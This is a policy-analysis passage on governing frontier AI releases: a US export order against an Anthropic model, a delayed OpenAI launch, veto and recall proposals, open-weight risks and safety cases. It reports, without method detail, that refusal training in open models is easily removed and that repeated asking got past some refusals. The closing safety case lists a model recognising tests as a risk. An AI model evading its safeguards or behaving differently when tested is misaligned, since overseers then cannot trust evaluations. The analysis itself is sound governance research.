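The other problem is whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Handing over model weights would probably qualify, but a Fable user only sends questions and gets answers. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not count as releasing it.

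The government's best reply would be that a rival can use distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules do not treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow copying should justify treating AI models differently from ordinary software.

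Harvard Law Review concludes that sanctions law would be an even weaker basis for the order, so its legal backing was doubtful. The department lifted the order a week after Legion Legaltech sued.

### Security or retaliation

Experts had warned that Mythos models could greatly speed up attacks on banks and other organisations with old, interconnected computer systems. If someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, the government had a legitimate reason to act quickly. Even the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a severe critique, accepts that the action may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same.

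The charge of political motive comes from an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which stopped contractors from using its AI in military work. The Center for American Progress argues that an administration that has a record of punishing its opponents and keeps its rules secret doesn't deserve the benefit of the doubt.

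The evidence about the government's motives is mixed. The government lifted the order after Anthropic had blocked the technique, and it also slowed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same month. Both actions fit the security explanation. But a ban based on nationality is an odd response to a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could exploit the fault as easily as a foreign one. Officials may have wanted to hurt Anthropic, or they may only have been in a hurry and used export law because it was the quickest tool they had. Published reasons would have helped settle the question, and would also have protected the government if its motives were good.

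### A voluntary system with an unpublished rulebook

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Executive Order 14409 took a much gentler approach. It told a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

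OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, instead of launching it publicly as planned. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that officials wanted time to assess what the model could do. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the public launch followed the next day, thirteen days late.

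The request was formally only advice, but it came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, and OpenAI waited for permission. It would presumably have kept waiting if officials had not answered, so in practice the request was an approval requirement with no deadline.

In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for information about software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that, according to CNBC's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI would also need government approval for the lists of partners who get early access to their most capable models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. This may be legally accurate, but it is hard to reconcile with the green light for GPT-5.6.

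The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and has kept it secret. As of October, Conner found it unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question became important in September, when the White House asked companies not to share new models with British testers.

Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release. He said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Astra therefore seems to have faced two outside checks, one by the committee and one by the government, and the public has not seen the reasoning behind either.

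Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president letting one party's campaign use a new model before an election while refusing it to the other, or holding back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. The Center has no evidence that either has happened. But under an unpublished framework, a rejected company could not compare its treatment with anyone else's.

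### The committee and the export order compared

| | OpenAI's committee | The Commerce Department's order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Promises to two attorneys general, and an unpublished contract | Export rules that may not cover the use of a model |
| Standard of proof | None published | None published |
| Reasons given | None for either formal delay | National security, without detailed written evidence, according to Anthropic |
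| Speed | Acts before release, but the length of its delays is unknown | Acted three days after launch, and lifted the order eighteen days later |
| Appeal | No published procedure | Anthropic negotiated, and another company sued |
| Independence | Close to OpenAI, with several shared directors | No ties to Anthropic, but part of an administration in dispute with it |

The committee has the firmer legal basis because OpenAI agreed to it, but it can stop only OpenAI's models, while the department can reach any American developer. Neither could do much about foreign developers, which limits the harm that a refusal prevents. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July, matched or beat both Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the United States would lose the AI race if it tied itself down with rules that other countries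 ignored, though that objection is weaker against a delay of two or three weeks.

Without a standard of proof, a developer cannot know what evidence would satisfy the overseer. This may matter less for the committee, whose members can explain privately what they want and, with enough expert help, judge the answer. The department's order left Anthropic arguing about a technique that, according to the company, officials had not fully described in writing.

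The timing also affects how much harm a mistaken veto does. If the committee wrongly delays a model, customers keep using the old one. When Anthropic switched off Fable, businesses that had already built it into their software lost it without notice. A veto after launch is still useful for faults that nobody could have found earlier. Anthropic complied on the same day, which shows how fast such a veto can work when the developer runs the service itself. For faults that testers could have found before launch, an earlier refusal would have been less disruptive for everyone.

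An appeal is easiest against a formal order. Legion Legaltech could go to court because the Commerce Department had issued one. OpenAI had agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, so neither it nor the customers waiting for the model had an order to challenge.

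## Public release of a model as a service

A developer that offers a model as a service runs it on its own computers, so it can restrict the model or switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. That prevents further use of the service but doesn't undo earlier harm. An attacker who has used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw, and a user who has saved instructions for growing a pathogen still has them. Thieves who have copied the weights can keep running the model. How reversible a launch is depends on how soon somebody notices trouble and how much harm a user can do before then. A week's delay is probably tolerable when a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but in that time criminals with a very good hacking model could break into a lot of hospitals.

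### Four proposals for launch

The compulsory test in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint could delay a release but not block it, and would start only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. In the text that Khan annotates, CAISI would test the system together with its safeguards, and predefined thresholds would determine when a later version needed a new test. Federal agencies could not use unevaluated frontier systems.

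Khan finds that a test without the power to block a release is workable for most purposes but weakest against catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo one. Companies could also launch if CAISI missed its deadline, so the test would constrain them least when CAISI was busiest. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that a stronger CAISI could help prevent harm, so that society relies less on accountability afterwards, but this is true only if the company acts on what CAISI tells it.

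Anthropic's framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It deals with the same four risks as Amodei's essay. Under the main enforcement option that Anthropic describes, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not published the required reports or obtained an independent evaluation.
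- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed.

The agency could then seek fines, or bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

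The proposal would restrict launches less than Amodei's accompanying essay suggests when it compares the proposed regulator to the FAA. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which could be almost six months old, and no clause requires a launch to wait for that review. A company with a clean record could therefore launch a dangerous model and hear from the agency only afterwards. The third ground would still give evaluators some influence before launch, because an evaluator given only three days with a model could report the short access and put the company's next release at risk.

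Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision, and AI companies would provide most of its funding. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before entering the American market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this gradual start with Amodei's wish for a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

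The fourth proposal, from the think tank Third Way, is for compulsory vetting. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) would have CAISI or government-licensed private auditors do it. A model that failed could not go on sale, though any decision to block it would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. This is a veto because it keeps failed models off the market, although Sexton denies wanting to give the government a "standing veto".

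| Proposal | Models covered | If the result is bad | If the overseer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The most capable, above a threshold not yet set | The company may launch, but must publish the findings and its response | The company may launch |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 FLOP, from developers above the revenue or spending threshold | The agency can seek fines or a ban on further releases | No launch has to wait for a review |
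| Hassabis | Those that reach set scores on regularly updated tests | At first the company decides; later the model cannot enter the US market | Not specified |
| Sexton | Defined by the scale of training and by capability | The model stays off the market for a limited time | Not specified |

The last column matters most for a small agency. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million. Hassabis and Sexton both seem to be describing an approval requirement, since a model that must pass before release would presumably have to wait until testing finished. Neither explains how to prevent a queue.

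Another weakness of Hassabis's plan is its funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare it to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because the companies they rated paid them. They would let industry fund the testing equipment but not the standards. They also warn that a one-time certificate means little for a system that keeps changing, and would rather certify the company's methods and continuous monitoring. This approach is sensible for ordinary releases, but it does not help an overseer who has just learned that a model can do something dangerous and has to decide whether the public should have it.

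### The European power of recall

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission the power to take a model off the market, backed by fines. *Article 93* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a model offered as a service, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same because there are no copies to collect.

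Before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce risk, an evaluation of the model must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level. The article doesn't attach this condition to withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". It seems odd to state a clearer standard of proof for the milder measure. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could make a vague promise to improve a filter enforceable without taking the model off the market.

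Developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and the Commission may act too slowly to affect the first weeks of a release. For comparison, Christoph looks at the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect but fined nobody in the first year. The unit that supervises the riskiest AI models is small, and one outside report recommended that it have at least 160 staff by 2030. A recall power held by such a body is better suited to lasting dangers than to those that do most of their damage in a week.

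### New York's abandoned release ban

New York briefly chose a different approach. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable ...". The Act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of weapon or autonomous behaviour.

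The amendments Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed that ban and a compulsory yearly audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's, mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them before they deploy a model in New York. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

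Even the original ban was not a veto, because it gave no official the job of approving models. The developer would have judged the risk itself and faced a penalty if it judged wrongly. Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her complaint has some merit, because a company can work with a vague standard if an overseer will explain it before launch, but planning is much harder if a court will interpret the standard after an accident.

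### A federal order that expires

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a stop power with more detailed limits than the European one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court.

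No other federal body could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. So officials could not use export rules to repeat the June order against Anthropic if their reason was an imminent catastrophe. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. Private auditors would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger, but the secretary would still need to act in time.

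The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves out information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form, but another general-purpose AI model doesn't count as "elsewhere". A developer therefore could not use this exemption just because a competitor's model gives the same answers. If regulators accepted that argument from every developer, they could not stop any of them once two dangerous models were on sale. In the formula for adding a veto, an equal model elsewhere reduces the value of refusing one release, but an overseer that has authority over both developers can refuse both.

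The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

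### Before or after the launch

The main reason to refuse a model before launch is that some harm happens faster than anyone can detect it. Refusing a launch is also less disruptive than withdrawing a model already in use, as the sudden loss of Fable showed. After launch, however, an overseer can use evidence of real misuse to decide whether to stop a model. An overseer can have both powers, and one that can withdraw a model quickly needs to refuse fewer launches.

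The first argument for giving overseers only the power to review is that the tests can establish little. Nguyen and colleagues think any standards body should say plainly that its early results deserve only provisional confidence. An overseer that vetoed models based on such results would often be wrong. Khan also sees legitimate value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, though this means nobody can stop a release.

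If a model stays current for six months, a thirty-day review takes up a sixth of that time. The company's own testers can work during the same thirty days, though, which weakens the objection that review delays release. The objection becomes serious if the agency is slow. As a warning, Sexton cites the FDA, which approved a sunscreen ingredient in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

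Blocking a release can sacrifice very large benefits when the model's dangerous ability is also its useful one. The summary that accompanied Amodei's essay reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. If a regulator had kept such a model from everyone, the flaws would have stayed open until an attacker or another model found them. This is the best argument for staged release, in which a developer gives the model to a few trusted users before the public. Sexton would start with the defenders of critical infrastructure, so they can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

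Developers should be free to install a patch that only tightens an AI model's safeguards and report it afterwards, because waiting for approval can allow more harm than the review prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty filter lets attackers do 2 units of harm a day and the developer has a patch ready. A thirty-day wait for approval would allow 60 units of harm. If one patch in a hundred would itself do 1,000 units of harm, and the overseer would catch 60 percent of those, review would prevent an average of only 6 units per patch.

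Requiring approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. A company with billions in revenue can pay for lawyers and wait a month, while a newcomer with one product may run out of money. Khan describes the tests and audits in OpenAI's blueprint as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds exempt most newcomers, but they would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Hassabis's scheme selects models by what they can do, so it would cover that company. Capability is the better criterion for a veto, and public money could pay for the newcomer's test.

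### A model with a new dangerous capability

The case for a veto at launch is fairly strong if tests suggest that a model can do something dangerous that no public model can. Outsiders would bear most of the harm, and the developer could undo only part of it. The overseer also has a finished model to examine and a narrow question to answer, such as whether the safeguards stop a novice from getting help with a pathogen. A veto would keep the capability from the public only until someone else released a similar model, perhaps within a few months, but that may be enough time to repair the safeguards or fix security flaws the model has found.

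In the earlier formula, suppose one such release in ten is dangerous, and withdrawal after launch would prevent 70 percent of the harm instead of 90. Suppose too that the loss from a wrong refusal is 100 units instead of 20, because the model is unusually useful. A veto then prevents 18 units of harm on average, against an average loss of 10 units from wrong refusals. If an equally capable model is already public, the veto prevents only 3.6 units of harm. A wrong refusal would also lose less, since customers could use the other model, but even at 20 units the veto would barely be worthwhile.

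An overseer should therefore be able to veto the first such release or allow it in a limited form, and should review it again once a comparable model is on sale. Of the four proposals, only Sexton's combines a power to refuse with staged access, though OpenAI's compulsory test would produce much of the evidence the overseer needs.

### A minor update

An audit of the records is enough for most changes to a model. Developers make changes constantly, and most are small, such as making answers shorter or programs less likely to crash. Developers can reverse these within hours, and an overseer that had to approve each one would have little time for anything else.

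It is hard to decide which updates are minor, as Boeing's MCAS software showed. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, where that change "necessitates" a new risk assessment. The definition is nearly circular, because a company would have to know whether a change needed assessing before it could tell whether the rule applied. The bill gives officials 180 days to write clearer criteria.

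A measurable rule would work better. The developer could run the same danger tests on every update and notify the overseer if a score rose by more than an agreed amount. The developer should compare each update with the last version the overseer reviewed, because otherwise twenty small increases could add up to a large one without the overseer being notified. An update with a large enough rise would count as a new release, which the overseer could veto.

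### New tools or permissions for an old model

A model that could only write text is a different product once it can run programs, send email or spend a customer's money. Its weights may not have changed, so a threshold based on computing power would miss the difference. The FRONTIER Act's definition does mention new features, and OpenAI's blueprint would have agencies judge systems as people actually use them.

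A developer can withdraw a tool it has given a model, but it cannot recall an email the model sent or restore someone else's files that the model deleted. An overseer can judge the addition of a tool well, since the model already has a track record and testers can concentrate on what the tool adds. But a veto often prevents little, because customers with API access can usually connect their own tools to the model.

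Binding review fits this case best. The overseer could require that the model get approval before making payments, keep a log of its actions, and stay out of systems the customer hasn't listed. The overseer would also need the power to stop the tool if it caused unexpected harm. A veto in advance would make sense only if the new permission were itself the dangerous capability, for example if it let a model that already hacks well attack outside systems without supervision.

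### Limited access for vetted users

A developer that gives a model to fifty hospitals and banks can monitor how they use it and cut any of them off. If the overseer refused this limited release too, it would lose evidence it needs to judge the wider release, and defenders would lose their head start. Notice to the overseer and a later audit should normally be enough. The FRONTIER Act goes further by not treating access mainly for evaluation as deployment.

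A vetted user may still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Anthropic's framework would require outsiders whose access could be misused to secure that access in proportion to its sensitivity. An overseer can check whether they do, and can review the developer's reasons for accepting or rejecting applicants. If officials approved each applicant instead, they could more easily favour their friends.

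A successful trial also leaves deliberate misuse untested. Hospitals and banks will find out whether the model is useful and whether it causes accidental damage, but they won't try to make a weapon with it. Before the developer opened the model to everyone, the overseer would still need testers to attack the safeguards as a criminal would. If the model has a new dangerous capability, the overseer should be able to veto the release at that step.

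## Release of model weights

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, switching the model off in June 2026 would have ended only Anthropic's own service. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept running the model, sharing it and training it further.

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. Suppose testers find a month after launch that a model will explain how to disable a hospital's backups. A developer that runs the model as a service can fix this for every user in an afternoon. A developer that has published the weights can release a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep using the original.

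### Safeguards that strangers can remove

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that is unusually good at hacking. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave out the screening and monitoring.

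The remaining safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer teaches a model to decline harmful requests. According to AISI, people with the weights can often reverse it easily by training the model further. The institute's testers rarely needed to do this. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks, and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits AISI's.

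A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who downloads the model has less to uncover. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool.

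Filtering training data probably works better for specialised facts than for hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried it on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched as a service on 23 October 2026 and whose weights it published on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of tasks, and the published version solved 81 percent.

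The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It achieved its stated aim on this test, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent. But these scores are for the model as Moonshot published it. Someone who trained it on hacking material might recover some of the lost ability, probably for far less than building the model cost.

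### Whether refusal prevents anything

Publishing weights is the strongest candidate for a veto among the four decisions because nobody can undo it, people outside the company suffer most of the harm, and testers can examine the finished model before release. A weaker power, such as ordering safeguards, is a poor substitute because people who download the model may remove those safeguards.

The main objection to a veto is that blocking a release achieves little if people can already download an equally dangerous model. With the invented figures used earlier, the availability of such a model was enough on its own to turn a veto's large gain into a small loss. An article in Lawfare argues that "the genie is out of the bottle" for hacking, because open models are already extremely useful to attackers.

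Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the gap on its own index of general ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures the gap in hacking.

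| Source | What it measures | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 175 days when its weights came out on 1 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability | The best open models since January 2026 | Four months on average |
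| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap is between two and seven months, depending on the model and the test. It has not narrowed steadily. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now", so a month's lead may be worth more than it used to be.

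These figures show how much time a veto could gain if a leading developer wanted to publish its best model. For other developers, the overseer needs to know the marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from models that people can already download. When Amazon published Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for four weeks and scored higher (337 against 323). Vetoing Ergo's release would have prevented little, unless it was better than Kimi at something particularly dangerous. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, so publishing its weights would have added much more risk.

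A delay of a few months can be valuable. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and let only selected defenders use it. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

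Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is only mildly reassuring, since attacks with downloaded weights are hard to trace. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a more worrying experiment. Its researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

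In biology, refusing a release for a few months might not give defenders enough time. Amodei worries in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. A refusal would then have to last much longer. The hacking comparisons also cannot show whether open models are catching up in biology, as AISI points out about its own tests.

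Comparing each model only with the last one is risky, as it is with minor updates to a service, because many small improvements could add up to a disaster. An exception for models that add no risk should therefore cover only those no more capable than a model that is already public.

A national veto also has limited reach. *Red Lines* (2026), an American study, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish capable models. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Until China cooperates, an American veto would mainly stop American developers, so it is most useful when an American model is ahead of every open model.

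### What people would lose

Open models let people build and use tools that no company sells. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone without a signal. Organisations that run open models can keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can change or retire the models they depend on. Some safety research also needs the weights, including some of AISI's.

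On 24 July 2026, while US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text and counts more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a few suppliers. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people can find and fix faults in an open model.

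Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with much of the letter and opposes banning open models as a category. He wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and doubts that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

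Hugging Face's use of the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July gives some support to the signatories' view. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are fair. Restricted access can help many defenders without giving attackers the model, but it helps only those the developer admits.

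Both camps have money at stake. Critics such as David Sacks warn that closed developers could use safety rules to hold back cheaper competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that open models run on. The Māori and cassava models are far below a dangerous level of capability, so a well-drawn rule would not restrict them.

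### How the law treats published weights

US courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects weights as speech. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the licence he needed to publish an encryption program. A district court treated the program as speech, but the appeal judges did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that machines run. The case set no binding precedent. Weights look more like object code, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument, though researchers publish them for others to study. Even if courts treated weights as speech, Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme could survive, provided Congress authorised it.

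American export rules generally don't cover software and technology published for anyone to obtain. Oddly, this means a company might need a licence to send weights privately to one foreign engineer, but not to post them for the whole world. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. It abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

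The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the required documentation. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of the most capable open models therefore have the same main duties as developers of closed ones. However, the Commission's power to recall models is much weaker for open ones, because it can stop the developer from distributing a model but nobody can collect the existing copies.

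In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the US government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet, because it had too little evidence of marginal risk. That was nearly two years before Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks end to end on its own. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing framework did not cover open models in August 2026. This omission is strange because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

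### Four possible rules

A government could require approval for every release, or only for models above a set level of dangerous capability. It could instead make developers sell access for some time before publishing the weights, or only require notice. The table applies each rule to two real models, assuming the overseer had authority over both developers.

| Rule | The Māori speech models | GLM-5.3 |
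|---|---|---|
| Veto on every release | Wait for approval | Waits for approval |
| Veto above a capability line | Published freely | Waits for approval |
| Waiting period after launch as a service | Published late | Published when the period ends, whatever testers find |
| Notification | Published after some paperwork | Published when Z.ai chooses |

If the overseer had a veto over every release, it would have too many harmless models to review, and developers without lawyers would face delays. Requiring only notification takes little effort and tells officials about releases in advance, but it does not let them block a release.

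Z.ai chose to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI published its assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September, when the weights were already public. Two weeks is enough to warn defenders, but an outside tester needs more time and the power to veto the release after testing.

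The best of these rules is a veto above a capability line, with notification for models near the line. Testers should measure a model's capability after trying to make it as dangerous as possible, since some of the people who download it will do the same. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss. It trained versions of the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that even these were less capable than its closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could do.

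### Publishing a model after six months as a service

Suppose a developer launches a model as a service and asks six months later to publish its weights. In that time, the model's filters have blocked 3,000 requests for help with dangerous pathogens, the developer has banned 400 accounts, and nobody has traced a serious attack to the model. The developer presents this as a clean record.

The service's record is clean, but once the weights are public, nobody can block those 3,000 requests or ban those accounts. The overseer should therefore treat the record mainly as a list of what people will try, and use it to design tests.

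Its testers spend six weeks on isolated computers removing the model's refusals and training it on dangerous material. They do the same to the best open model already available. The developer's model then solves 58 percent of hacking tasks and the open model 60 percent, so blocking the release would do almost nothing for computer security. On tasks that measure how much a model helps a novice grow a pathogen, the developer's model scores 45 percent, above the overseer's limit of 30 percent, and the open model scores 20 percent.

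The developer cannot release the hacking ability without the biological knowledge, because both are in the same weights. The overseer should veto the release. This does less harm than blocking the original launch would have, since customers still have the service, but it does harm researchers who need the weights and hospitals that cannot send data outside. The developer could train another version without the biological material, though this could take months and the new version would need the same tests.

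When the overseer refuses the release in mid-January, it should set a date to review the decision, perhaps in four months, or sooner if circumstances change. If a foreign developer publishes a model in February that scores 47 percent on the biology tasks, the overseer should allow the release it refused, unless the foreign model is much harder to obtain or run. If nothing comparable has appeared by the mid-May review, the refusal is still keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation, and the overseer should renew it.

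## Acceptance of safety cases

In the invented example of the six-month-old service, the developer and the overseer agreed on the facts but disagreed about what those facts proved. A safety case makes such disagreements visible because the developer must write down each step from its test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough. Whoever can reject that argument may also control the decision that depends on it, even if no law grants them a veto.

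### How a case is built

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "employees can use this model for six months without a significant risk of catastrophe". The argument divides this into smaller claims and explains why together they support the main claim. Evidence supports the smaller claims. The case also relies on assumptions, for example that nobody will give the model new tools.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a case about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The table sets out the third of the case's eight main claims.

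| Part | In Anthropic's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Severe misalignment that runs through the model's behaviour, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely |
| Argument | Four separate reasons each make it unlikely or somewhat unlikely |
| Evidence | Experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their alignment |
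| Assumption | Models do not recognise tests much more often than Anthropic believes |

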